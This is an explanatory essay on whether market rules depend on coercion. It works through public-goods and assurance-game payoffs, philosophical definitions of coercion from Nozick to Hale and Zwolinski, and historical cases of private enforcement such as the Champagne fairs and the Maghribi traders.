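# Does enforcing market rules depend on coercion? Persuasion, compliance and collective problems

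## The question and a worked example of a collective problem

Market rules set what people may own, trade or emit, and on what terms. Property, contract and fraud law are familiar examples. A newer one is the tradable cap, under which a government issues a limited number of pollution permits that firms can buy and sell. Courts, police and regulators enforce most of these rules and can fine or imprison people who break them. The question is whether market rules, and large-scale cooperation in general, need that threat, or whether persuasion, reputation and voluntary pledges could uphold them.

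Persuasion means changing what people do by giving them reasons, information or appeals, without changing their material payoffs. Coercion, as a working definition, means getting someone to act by force or by a credible threat to make them worse off. Governments often choose between the two. A government that wants cleaner factories can support a voluntary programme, a set of pledges or standards that no law requires anyone to join or keep. Or it can pass a mandate, a legal requirement backed by penalties.

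The belief that words alone are not enough is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other side will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain people who have no coercive power to fear. *Beyond Markets and States*, the Nobel lecture of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), describes how economists and political scientists saw the problem by the mid-twentieth century. They thought markets handled private goods well, and that for everything else a government had to force self-interested people to contribute. Ostrom spent much of her career collecting cases that don't fit this view.

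### Three claims that need separating

Someone who holds that market rules depend on coercion could mean any of these:

- Market rules are coercive by nature. This is a conceptual claim, about what a property right or an enforceable contract is.
- Large groups fail to cooperate unless someone coerces them. This is a causal claim, and evidence bears on it.
- Governments are therefore justified in using coercion. This is a moral claim.

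Suppose the conceptual claim is true, and owning a field simply means having the power to call in force against trespassers. We still couldn't infer how ten thousand people would behave without police. They might leave one another's fields alone out of habit or to stay on good terms, in which case the causal claim is false. It is also possible for the conceptual claim to be false and the causal claim true. Rules of trade might not be coercive by nature, but conventions that suit everyone who follows them, like driving on one side of the road. The same people could still fail to pay for a flood barrier until somebody taxed them.

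It is easy to move from the causal claim to the moral one without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a village threatened by tigers, where the villagers propose a fence and one of them refuses to help collect wood. The refusal seems unfair because the fence will protect the refuser too, but unfairness alone does not entitle the others to use force. Perhaps they should just build the fence and think less of their neighbour. To justify force, they must also show at least that the fence matters enough and that they cannot reasonably expect to get it built without sanctions. Even then, a villager who never wanted to belong to the group can ask why they should be bound by its standards of reasonableness.

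So the causal claim can be true when the moral claim is false, and vice versa. People in a town might pay for a firework display only if the council makes them, yet the display might not be worth making anyone pay for. In the reverse case, gossip among traders might keep fraud rare enough for a market to thrive, but a state could still be right to punish the occasional swindler for the victim's sake.

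The conceptual claim does not settle the moral one either. Someone might argue that a cap on emissions needs no special defence, because private property already rests on force and the cap is just one more forceful rule. If private property does rest on force, the cap is not unusual in being coercive. That does not show it is a good rule, since bad rules can be coercive too.

### What makes a problem collective

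The causal claim gets most of its plausibility from collective problems, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Free riding is taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that tend to produce the problem: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others give, each member loses more by contributing than their own contribution brings back to them, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest. Each person can then reason that if the others are contributing, the benefit will arrive anyway, and if they are not, one more contribution won't produce it. When everyone reasons like this, nobody contributes, and the collective problem occurs without free riding because there are no contributions to benefit from.

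This problem arises with two kinds of goods. A public good is hard to keep people from using, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Ostrom gives national defence and weather forecasts as examples. A common-pool resource, such as a fish stock or groundwater, is just as hard to keep people from using, but whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Early in her career, Ostrom studied a coastal groundwater basin in California where public and private water companies pumped so much that seawater began to seep in. "Contributing" there meant pumping less. Pollution has the same form, and arguably so does honest trade, since every trader gains from a market where people keep their word, but each can gain a little more by cheating.

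### Ten people with ten units each

Suppose ten people hold 10 units each. Each person privately decides how many to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. An organiser triples the fund and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they gave anything.

Each unit in the fund becomes 3 units, which are split equally among the ten people, so each person receives 0.3. Someone who gives a unit therefore loses 0.7 overall, while the other nine people receive 2.7 between them. If a person gives *c* units and the whole group gives *C*, that person ends with 10 − *c* + 0.3*C*.

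Each person ends with 30 if everyone gives everything, and with the original 10 if nobody gives anything. If one person gives nothing while the other nine give everything, the free rider keeps 10 and collects 27 from the fund, for a total of 37, while the others get 27 each. The last column below includes a fine of 0.8 for every unit a person keeps.

| Others who give all 10 | Payoff from giving all | Payoff from keeping all | Payoff from keeping all, with the fine |
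| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 30 | 37 | 29 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 | 11 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

Without the fine, keeping everything beats giving everything by 7 in every row. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is best for a self-interested player whatever the others do. A player who learns that all nine others will give has no more reason to give than before.

The middle row also shows that four contributors are enough to leave even the contributors better off (12) than if nobody gave (10). A minority could therefore fund the whole project and still gain. But each of the four would do better by dropping out, and would see the six people who gave nothing get 22 each.

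Any penalty above 0.7 per withheld unit makes giving more profitable than withholding. At 0.8, the person who would have made 37 by free riding makes 29, while giving pays 30. Once the fine is certain, self-interested players all give and nobody pays it. All ten could vote for it on selfish grounds, since it moves each of them from 10 to 30. Hobbes makes roughly this case for the state. If a ruler will compel either everybody or nobody, each person should prefer that everybody be compelled. But someone has to watch the contributions, and how well real penalties work depends on the chance of getting caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties as exchanging one free rider problem for a more tolerable one, because the group now spends resources on surveillance and punishment that it would have saved if members contributed willingly.

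Each giver's return shrinks as the group grows. With two players and the same tripling, each unit given returns 1.5 to its giver, and there is no longer a collective problem. If both give, each gets 30. If only one gives, the giver gets 15 and the free rider 25. If neither gives, each has 10. The sociologist Heckathorn (1996) calls a game with this ordering of payoffs the privileged game, borrowing a word from the economist Mancur Olson, and points out that it contains no dilemma, since what is best for each is also best for both. The same is true in a large group if the good is valuable enough to each member.

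People only partly follow the incentives shown in the table for the ten-person game. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports experiments in which students played a similar game over ten rounds, for course credit or cash. Some groups had ten members and the same return of 0.3 per unit, though each player had 50 tokens a round instead of 10. Self-interested players who think ahead should give nothing in any round, because they have no reason to give in the last round, hence none in the one before, and so on back to the start. The groups fell short of the best joint outcome, and in some set-ups giving drifted down towards zero. But in most experiments players were still giving a notable amount in the final round. In groups of a hundred, between 35 and 40 per cent of players gave nothing in round ten, while another 15 to 20 per cent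 gave everything they had. The count of free riders is probably too high, because the software entered a zero for any student who failed to log in.

### When people would contribute if the others did

Suppose one rule changes, so that the fund pays out only if all ten people give all 10 units, and otherwise the contributions are lost. A sea wall is similar, because a single gap lets the water in. If everyone gives, each person still ends with 30. A person who gives nothing ends with 10 whatever the others do, and a person who gives all 10 while someone else holds back ends with 0.

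This is an assurance problem: each person wants to contribute provided the others do. In the original game, being the only free rider had a higher payoff (37) than joint contribution (30). Here joint contribution has the highest payoff, and Heckathorn describes the difference between the two kinds of game as a swap of the two most valued payoffs. *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives pest control and guarding coastal fishing grounds against mechanised boats as cases where nobody benefits until everybody makes some minimum effort.

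Nobody in the sea-wall game is tempted to cheat, but ten people who would all happily build the wall can still fail to build it if they doubt one another. Giving is worth the risk only if the chance that all nine others will give is above one in three, because 30 times that chance has to exceed the safe 10. If the nine decide independently, a player has to be about 89 per cent sure of each one. In a group of a hundred, the figure is about 99 per cent.

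Information alone may fix this. If the ten meet and each says they intend to give, they have good reason to believe one another, because someone who secretly plans to withhold gets 10 either way and gains nothing by lying. The same announcement is much less credible in the original game, where someone who plans to keep everything earns 0.3 on every unit that others are persuaded to give. Liars and honest people would therefore both say they intend to give.

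The same payoffs in money can make a different game for different people, so it can be hard to tell which game a real case is. Suppose someone in the original game would feel bad about exploiting contributors, to a degree worth 8 units, but would feel no guilt about keeping their money when nobody else gives. If the others all give, free riding is now worth 29 to this person and giving is worth 30. If nobody else gives, keeping everything is still better, 10 against 3. For that person the collective problem has become an assurance problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an opposing motive: the wish not to be a "sucker" on whom others ride can stop people contributing even when they would gain by it. Both motives make a person's choice depend on what they expect others to do, and persuasion can influence those expectations.

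### The means, from argument to force

There are more ways of getting people to contribute than talking to them and fining them. In rough order of severity, with their effect on the original ten-person game:

1. Reasons. Someone explains that the group gains 3 for every unit given, or reports what others intend to do. The payoffs stay as they were.
2. Praise and blame. No units change hands, but a person who cares about the others' opinion, or their own, may give up the extra 7.
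3. Payment. A reward above 0.7 per unit given makes giving the best choice. Buying all hundred units this way costs more than 70, out of a total gain of 200, and the bill returns every time the group plays. A fine that works collects nothing.
4. Exclusion. The group refuses to deal with non-contributors or shuts them out of the benefit. The lone free rider then ends with 10 instead of 37. This is cheap where a gate is possible, as at a theatre, and not much use for clean air.
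5. Fines. Above 0.7 per withheld unit, they reverse the best choice.
6. Physical force. Someone seizes the 10 units, or locks up the person who won't hand them over. It works even on people whom no threat moves, and it usually stands behind the fine, for those who refuse to pay.

Reasons, praise and blame are persuasion as defined above, and fines and physical force are plainly coercion. Payment and exclusion are harder to classify. A payment is an offer and threatens nobody, though a government may have raised the money through taxes. Exclusion leaves its targets worse off, but those who exclude them may only be declining to deal with people they never owed anything, and rival definitions of coercion classify it differently. Whether blame is coercive is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion excludes mere disapproval from the concept. John Stuart Mill,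 whom the entry also discusses, distinguished persuading or entreating a person from compelling them, but he also wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma could bind as tightly as law.

Regulators often use several of these means in sequence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. An inspector starts at the base with discussion and appeals to social responsibility, moves up to sanctions, and keeps coercion as the last resort. A firm that complies at the base may have found the inspector's argument convincing, or it may have noticed the penalties further up. The two firms look the same from the outside, so it is hard to attribute compliance to persuasion when a penalty was also available.

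## Are the rules of a market coercive in themselves?

Most modern philosophical work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who later wrote one of the best-known defences of libertarianism. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, one person coerces another if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to keep the other person from doing something.
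2. The coercer communicates with them.
3. The message is that if they do it, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it.
4. They find the message credible.
5. They don't do it.
6. Part of their reason is to make the consequence less likely.

A landowner who puts up a sign threatening to prosecute trespassers can meet all six conditions for coercion. A walker who would like to cut across the field, but reads the sign, believes it and goes the long way round, is coerced. A second walker who reads the same sign but was never going to cross is not coerced, because the sixth condition isn't met.

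Under Nozick's conditions, direct force, such as carrying a trespasser off the land, is not coercion, and a threat that somebody defies is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers reject both restrictions. Police officers and prison guards, after all, use threats and physical force together for the same purpose. For markets, though, the third condition is the bigger difficulty.

### Worse off than what?

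A robber and an employer who will pay you only if you work both attach an unattractive consequence to refusing. Most philosophers call the robber's demand a threat and the employer's proposal an offer, and they tell the two apart by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline. Refusing a robber leaves you worse off than you would normally be, while refusing a holiday salesman just leaves you without a holiday, as you were before. By this test, "your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but might be an offer from a drug company whose product would save your life.

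Maximilian Kiener's entry on coercion in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes a statistical baseline, what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, what ought to happen. The two usually agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer against the statistical baseline, since the slave would otherwise get the usual beating, but a threat against the moral baseline, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

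Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), still the starting point for work in this area, uses the moral baseline. For Wertheimer, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. A boss who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" can therefore coerce a worker, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Philosophers who want a definition free of moral terms point to a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". That threat may be legitimate, but it seems just as coercive as a robber's.

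The statistical baseline gives an odd result for established laws. If the police have arrested trespassers for a century, arrest is what a trespasser normally gets, so threatening it would not count as coercive. It would be odd if a law stopped being coercive just because it had been enforced for a long time. For wage offers, the philosopher David Zimmerman instead asked how the worker would fare if the employer were not interfering. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. By the same comparison, trespass law is coercive however old it is, since without enforcement the walker could cross the land.

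### The libertarian answer and its circle

Libertarians usually define coercion in terms of people's rights. In Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007), the economist Daniel Klein defines it as physical aggression, or the threat of it, against someone's property, which includes their own person. By this definition, an employer who offers very low pay isn't coercing anyone, but a government that threatens to punish the employer for it is.

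Other libertarians defend this narrow usage by pointing to the consequences of a broader one. In an essay on the Mises Institute site, the economist Murray Rothbard objects that his fellow economist Friedrich Hayek counted even a spouse's nagging as coercion, though the other partner is free to leave. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues in Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* that if refusing to deal with someone counted as coercion, no transaction would be voluntary and even negotiation would look suspect.

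Nobody can tell who the aggressor is until they know who owns what. Suppose villagers have always grazed animals on a common, and one of them fences it off and threatens anyone who steps inside. Anyone who does so is an intruder if the fencer owns the land, but if the village owns it, the fencer is using force against people who have done nothing wrong. Bruenig (2015), in *Why Have Property At All?*, quotes the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski conceding that someone who fences off open land in this way certainly appears to be initiating force. In Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues more generally that the claim that unrestricted markets maximise liberty is plausible only if liberty already means respect for the property rights in dispute. Even an article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, says it begs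 the question to assume that everything states do is coercive and everything markets do is voluntary.

Klein replies that the norms of ownership are close to universal, begin with each person's ownership of themselves and do not depend on government decree. If that is right, the argument is not strictly circular, because the definition of coercion follows from a prior theory of ownership. But then the argument depends entirely on that theory. If villagers think the common is theirs, a definition under which the fence coerces nobody will not change their minds.

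The narrow definition also has trouble with monopoly. A sole employer who refuses to hire you uses no more force than one of fifty employers would, but the refusal matters far more. Hayek made an exception for such cases. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, an article in *Reason Papers*, quotes him as saying that a person's terms for a service can be coercion only if the service is crucial to the buyer's existence or to what the buyer most values. Epstein also grants that a monopolist's refusal is more potent.

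### Hale's argument, step by step

Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, took the opposite view. Robert Hale was a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, and he was criticising a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and mostly leave industry alone, and thought this would leave people with very little coercion in their lives. Hale's argument against him has four steps:

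1. Property is a right to exclude. Carver had described the government as merely stopping non-owners from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that non-owners may not touch the property even peacefully.
2. The state backs this right with force where necessary.
3. The owner can lift the ban or keep it in place. Keeping it narrows other people's options, so they will do things for the owner to get it lifted.
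4. People who act to escape a worse alternative that someone else controls are acting under coercion.

It follows that property is coercive. In Hale's small example, a passer-by pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the alternatives are to go without or to meet another owner's terms. His large example is factory work. A person with no money still has to eat. No law forbids eating, but all food has an owner, and taking it is illegal. Growing food requires land and making goods to sell requires equipment, and other people own both. The only legal way to stay alive is to work on an employer's terms.

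Hale thought this pressure ran in both directions. Customers can withhold their cash and workers can withhold their labour. When an employer pays more than subsistence wages for fear that workers will leave, the workers have coerced the employer. Each person's income then depends on their coercive power relative to everyone else's.

Most readers will object at the fourth step, since selling peanuts looks like an offer. Hale replied that people cannot draw the line between threats and promises without bringing in morality. A driver might say "pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care not to hit you". This has the form of a promise to help for a fee, but most people would call it a threat, because the driver already has a duty to take care. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If it means threatening to break a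 moral duty, condemning an act because it is coercive is circular. Hale therefore used the word without moral judgement, and insisted that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third depends on what we compare the passer-by's situation with. The passer-by has fewer options than if this one bag were free to take, but perhaps more than in a town where nobody could own peanuts, because few people would roast them for strangers to take. Hale could accept this as a point about whether property is a good thing and still say that the five cents is compulsory, just as a tobacco tax is compulsory even though a smoker can avoid it by not smoking.

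The definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| What counts as coercion | Arresting a peaceful trespasser | A low wage offer | A minimum wage law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force or threats against a person or their rightful property | No, if the owner's title is good | No | Yes |
| Threatening to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, with no reasonable way out | Only if the trespasser had a right to be there | Only if the employer owes the worker more | Only if employers ought to be free to pay less |
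| Any pressure from another person's power over one's options | Yes | Yes, and so is the worker's power to refuse | Yes |

Hale also claimed that taking control of a factory from its owner and giving it to public officials, a guild or a union would transfer the constraint on people without adding to it or subtracting from it. He allowed that people might end up with more or less power to do what they want, as when traffic police make it easier for everyone to get about. But he offered no way to measure constraint, so the claim is difficult to test, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Suppose one owner controls every job in a valley, and a reform divides the plant among twenty competing firms. Each new owner can still exclude workers, but being turned away by one of them harms a worker much less. Hale himself wrote that an employer's threat to withhold pay is effective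 in proportion to how hard it is to get a job elsewhere.

### Kidneys, company towns and safety rules

In 2026 Zwolinski returned to the question in a journal paper and a summary post, both called *Are Markets Coercive?*. His test case is bodily integrity. The state enforces people's right to keep their own organs as well as their property, and this narrows the options of a patient who will die without a kidney transplant. By Hale's reasoning, someone who declines to donate is coercing the patient, which Zwolinski thinks looks like a reduction to absurdity. He also argues that if coercion is everywhere, the concept can't be used to pick out the arrangements worth criticising. That is awkward for the progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives who now cite Hale against capitalism.

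Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, reports that Hale was never happy with the word "coercion", tried "pressure" and "influence" instead, and held that condemning any instance requires a further moral premise. A follower of Hale can therefore accept that the refusal in the kidney case limits the patient's options and still consider it perfectly legitimate. Hale had already said much the same of workers who withhold their labour, and he did not conclude that anyone should make them work.

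On the second point, Hale used the ubiquity of coercion to rebut the argument that regulation brings force into a part of life that had none. Samuels describes Hale's complaint about *Coppage v. Kansas*, a 1915 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that stopped employers from making workers promise to stay out of unions. Hale thought Justice Pitney, who wrote the opinion, had noticed the union's coercion but missed the employers'. A court that recognizes both has to decide who may coerce whom. This reply defends Hale, but not people who treat his argument as a judgment on capitalism.

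Zwolinski's own proposal is closer to Hale's view than his criticisms suggest. He accepts that markets involve coercion, because the state enforces property rights that restrict people's options, and he treats the moral weight of that coercion as a matter of degree. In his view, it carries less weight when people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe, and power is dispersed.

A company town does badly on all three. One firm owns the mine, the houses and the shop, so a miner who rejects its terms loses a job, a home and credit for food, and the same manager decides all of it. In a competitive labour market with a decent safety net, someone who turns down one employer can find similar pay elsewhere and will not starve in the meantime. Without the safety net, even a worker with fifty possible employers can refuse any one of them but not all of them, which was Hale's point about the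 factory. Epstein's defence of free labour contracts relies on most labour markets being intensely competitive, and it is much weaker where they are not.

Workplace safety rules are harder to judge. A law that requires guards on saws threatens the employer with a fine, and it also prevents workers from taking an unguarded job at higher pay. Epstein illustrates this second effect with an old legal precedent that lets a schoolmaster sue a competitor who scares pupils away with a gun, even if the gun was never pointed at the schoolmaster. In a company town, miners lose little from the rule because they could not have bargained for higher pay anyway, and it protects their limbs and limits the firm's power. In a competitive market, some workers might have preferred the money. In both places, dispersal of power counts against the rule, because people can leave an employer more easily than a state.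 Zwolinski's framework has no formula for weighing these considerations, so two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about the law.

### Domination without threats

The mine owner may never evict anyone or even mention eviction. Some philosophers think the miners still have a complaint, but that coercion is the wrong name for it. Philip Pettit calls it domination. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the idea, one person dominates another if they can impose their will at any time, however rarely they do. Miners in that position have to watch what they say about the owner. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, uses a related idea to explain what is wrong with coercion itself: a mugger wrongs you by putting you under their power.

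Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) applies this way of thinking to the workplace, where managers can govern employees who have little say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Markets* lists Anderson among recent writers on alternatives to the hierarchical firm. The phrase is older than her book, and Samuels notes that an earlier legal writer had named Hale as an originator of the concept of "private government".

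The concept of domination distinguishes the company town from the competitive market more clearly than Hale's usage does. An employer whose staff could all leave tomorrow for the same pay can't impose much on them. Testing for domination means asking who could interfere and what would stop them, which mostly avoids the baseline problem. But even a just state must be capable of dominating its citizens to keep order against people who defy it, so replacing a manager's discretion with an inspector's helps only if something constrains the inspector. The concept also doesn't support the claim that market rules are coercive by nature, because the same property law can apply in a company town, where one firm has power over the miners, and in a city with five hundred employers, where no firm has that power over workers.

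Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, criticizes markets for a separate reason. She calls a choice involuntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. A person who takes a wretched job to avoid hunger is forced in this sense, even if nobody has threatened or dominated them.

### Should economists count coercion as a cost?

In 2007 Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, asked whether economists should count the loss of liberty against a policy. Klein, who wrote the lead essay, had sent a questionnaire to the 659 economists who signed a statement in favour of raising the US minimum wage. Ninety-five replied, about one in seven, and more than half of them said the minimum wage was not coercive in any significant sense. Because so few replied and all of them came from one side of the debate, the survey is weak evidence about economists in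 general. Klein took the replies as a sign that disagreements about policy go together with disagreements about the word "coercion". That is plausible, though people may choose their definition to suit the policy they favour.

Klein wanted economists to admit when a policy is coercive and then argue about whether it is worthwhile. He treated liberty as a maxim that holds "ninety-something percent of the time", and suggested that some coercive rules might be good, such as those in Montana that let a neighbour's cattle graze on unfenced land.

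Murphy doubted that there is a single concept of coercion. Economists assume that both sides gain from uncoerced exchange, so they need only exclude the deals in which that assumption fails. Those need not be the deals that matter when we ask what governments may do. Murphy also showed that whether a minimum wage law counts as coercive can depend on the test used. He summarised Nozick's test as whether the recipient would rather never have received the proposal. The government proposes to enforce labour contracts above a certain wage and penalise the rest. Employers would presumably prefer that to no enforcement at all, so the law is not coercive by this test. Measured from a moral baseline, it is coercive if governments ought to enforce every labour contract. The first result depends on treating the enforcement and the penalty as one proposal, because an employer might welcome the enforcement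 and still regard the penalty as a threat. Murphy concluded that there is no right answer, and that the real dispute is about what rights people have and what governments should aim at.

Epstein thought Murphy should have first decided what coercion is between individuals and only then asked when a state may use it. He argued that a democratic vote may justify a coercive law, but that neither the vote nor applying the law to everyone makes it less coercive. He agreed that the state's support for market institutions is also coercive, and defended it on the ground that it makes more gains from trade possible.

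His concession causes a problem for Klein's accounting. If the coercion in a minimum wage law counts as a cost, so should the coercion involved in enforcing property and contracts, and economists would then need to estimate the net change from one set of rules to another. Klein avoids this by taking ownership as the starting point. Counting coercion separately also risks double counting, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis should already include an employer's lost profits and a worker's lost job offers. The economist Edward Glaeser, who also took part, had a better reason for counting it separately: governments have abused their control over the tools of violence for millennia. A new coercive power therefore brings a risk of misuse beyond the immediate gains and losses, and economists can try to estimate that risk without agreeing on whether property is coercive.

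### What remains of the conceptual claim

Murphy may well be right that ordinary usage can't settle what coercion is, but some definitions suit a given question better than others. To find out whether people would keep market rules without threats, we need a definition that counts legitimate threats as well as illegitimate ones, which a moral baseline doesn't do. The philosopher William Edmundson pointed out that, measured from such a baseline, a just state's police coerce nobody, because punishing wrongdoers leaves them no worse off than they ought to be. By the same reasoning, a perfectly just market could count as free of coercion even if armed guards enforced its rules.

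If we instead compare a person's situation with what it would be if nobody enforced the rule, Hale's first two steps hold up. A state that enforces property and contracts coerces the people who would otherwise break them. It doesn't follow that the peanut seller is coercive, because that also requires the fourth step, which removes any difference between a threat and an ordinary offer. A commune that guarded its granary against thieves would coerce them in the same way as the state does, so this kind of coercion is not unique to markets.

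Legal philosophers also disagree about whether enforcement is part of a legal rule. Joseph Raz held that law needs the right authority behind it but not force. Ekow Yankah replies that if a system could not even in theory compel a lawbreaker to obey, we should doubt that it is law. Robert Hughes argues that a state may be entitled to make some laws that it is not entitled to enforce, depending partly on whether people would comply without coercion. If Yankah is right, legal market rules are coercive by nature, but largely because they are laws. Traders' customs can settle who owns what and when payment is due without police, although shutting out a trader who breaks a custom would also be coercion in Hale's sense.

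## Markets that ran without state courts

A trader who cheats a customer usually loses that customer's business, and sometimes the loss is enough to keep the trader honest without any court. Suppose cheating brings a one-time gain of 50 and each period of honest trade is worth 10. The trader values a payment due next period at 0.9 of the same payment today, a ratio economists call the discount factor. Next period's trade is then worth 9 today, and the following period's is worth 8.1. If trade would otherwise continue forever, the trader would lose future business worth 90 today by cheating, which is more than the gain of 50, so the trader does better by staying honest.

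If *g* is the gain from cheating, *v* the value of each period's trade and *d* the discount factor, cheating does not pay when

*g* < *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

This condition assumes that the cheat never trades again, so it is sensitive to who finds out and how soon.

| After the trader cheats | Value of the trade lost | Is honesty worth it, against a gain of 50? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every future partner knows at once | 90 | Yes |
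| Only half of future partners ever learn | 45 | No |
| Everyone learns, but only after six more periods of trade | 48 | No |
| Everyone knows at once, but trade happens only every second period | 43 | No |

With these numbers, honesty is more profitable than cheating only if more than five in nine future partners learn of the cheating. Gossip spreads the news in a village, but in a larger market somebody has to collect the information and pass it on.

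### A judge with no police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models one way to enforce market rules without state courts. Its example is the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often showed samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A merchant could send poor goods, go home and never come back, and no court at the fair could then seize anything.

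In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a partner behaved before. Without some institution, everyone cheats. The economists add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but has no police:

1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who made the check can complain, at some cost, and the judge establishes the truth.
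4. The judge awards damages, which the cheat may refuse to pay.
5. An unpaid award goes on record, and later partners who check refuse to deal with the cheat.

If each check costs 2 in the example above, honest trade is worth 8 a period and future trade is worth 72. The award has to cost the cheat at least 50, or cheating would still be profitable after damages. It can't cost more than 72, because the cheat would then rather give up trading than pay. The victim must also receive enough to cover the cost of complaining. If each check costs 5, no award works, because future trade is worth only 45, which is less than the 50 needed to deter cheating.

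Merchants might be tempted to skip the check and leave others to punish cheats, a problem called second-order free riding. To discourage this, the model lets only those who checked bring a complaint, so anyone who skips the check is easy to cheat. When the system works, nobody cheats or complains, and checking is the only running cost. The system also needs an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can sometimes resist a judge who threatens to invent a bad record, because anyone who pays once can expect further demands. They thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a genuine bad record.

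Historians dispute how far medieval merchants enforced their own rules. The legal historian Emily Kadens argues that private judges had no uniform merchant law to apply. According to her *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, while customs varied from place to place and merchants coped by using local brokers. Her earlier *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004) argues that merchant custom operated within a framework of police power and might have failed without it. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) says outright that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges.

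This evidence weakens the fairs as an example of private law more than it weakens the model. Milgrom and colleagues had already accepted that the judge might be a local official, and they noted that the fairs jailed any cheat caught on the spot. They wanted to explain why a merchant who had left would pay. If a public court couldn't reach that merchant either, its judgments still depended on other merchants refusing to trade with him.

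### The Maghribi traders

The best-documented and most disputed case is that of the Maghribis, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their business letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A merchant there might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference.

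The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the Maghribis controlled their agents through a "coalition". Merchants shared news of cheating by letter and then refused to hire the cheat as an agent. People who owed the cheat money might also withhold it. The group was fairly large. Greif (2012) reports in *The Maghribi traders* that the two leading traders had more than 550 associates between them.

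Greif argues that merchants who had lost nothing still had a reason to join in shunning a known cheat, because the cheat would be a worse employee even if no more dishonest by nature than anyone else. Suppose an agent's job pays 10 a period, the agent can steal 50, and one job in five ends each period because trade moves elsewhere. An agent in good standing who can find another job straight away has 90 to lose by stealing. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire has only the current job to lose, worth about 26, and so will steal again. To prevent this, a merchant would have to pay the cheat more than 19 a period, but can hire someone with a clean record for 10. Shunning cheats is therefore in each merchant's own interest, provided they expect the others to do the same.

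Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this account. They point out that the Maghribis registered partnerships in court and took disputes to both Jewish and Muslim judges. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Maghribis also went into business with Muslims, whom a Maghribi boycott could not easily punish. News travelled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif replies that a boycott doesn't require everybody to know, as long as merchants can find out about an agent before hiring him.

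Edwards and Ogilvie read the same letters very differently from Greif. In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa complained from Jerusalem that people kept repeating a story that he had taken a Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie note that the letter mentions accusations made in a "court". They find only one correspondent who broke off contact, and who was doing business with Abun again within four years. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and cites another letter in which Abun says that nobody in the region will be his partner.

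In another case, from around 1040, a merchant in Egypt complained repeatedly to a court about an agent in Tunisia, but the agent's behaviour did not change. The merchant then threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere, particularly in Jerusalem. When a power of attorney reached Tunisia, people who owed the agent money stopped paying. Greif reads this as pressure from other traders, set off by a legal document. Edwards and Ogilvie say the document concerned a different dispute and the debts were owed to the agent's late father.

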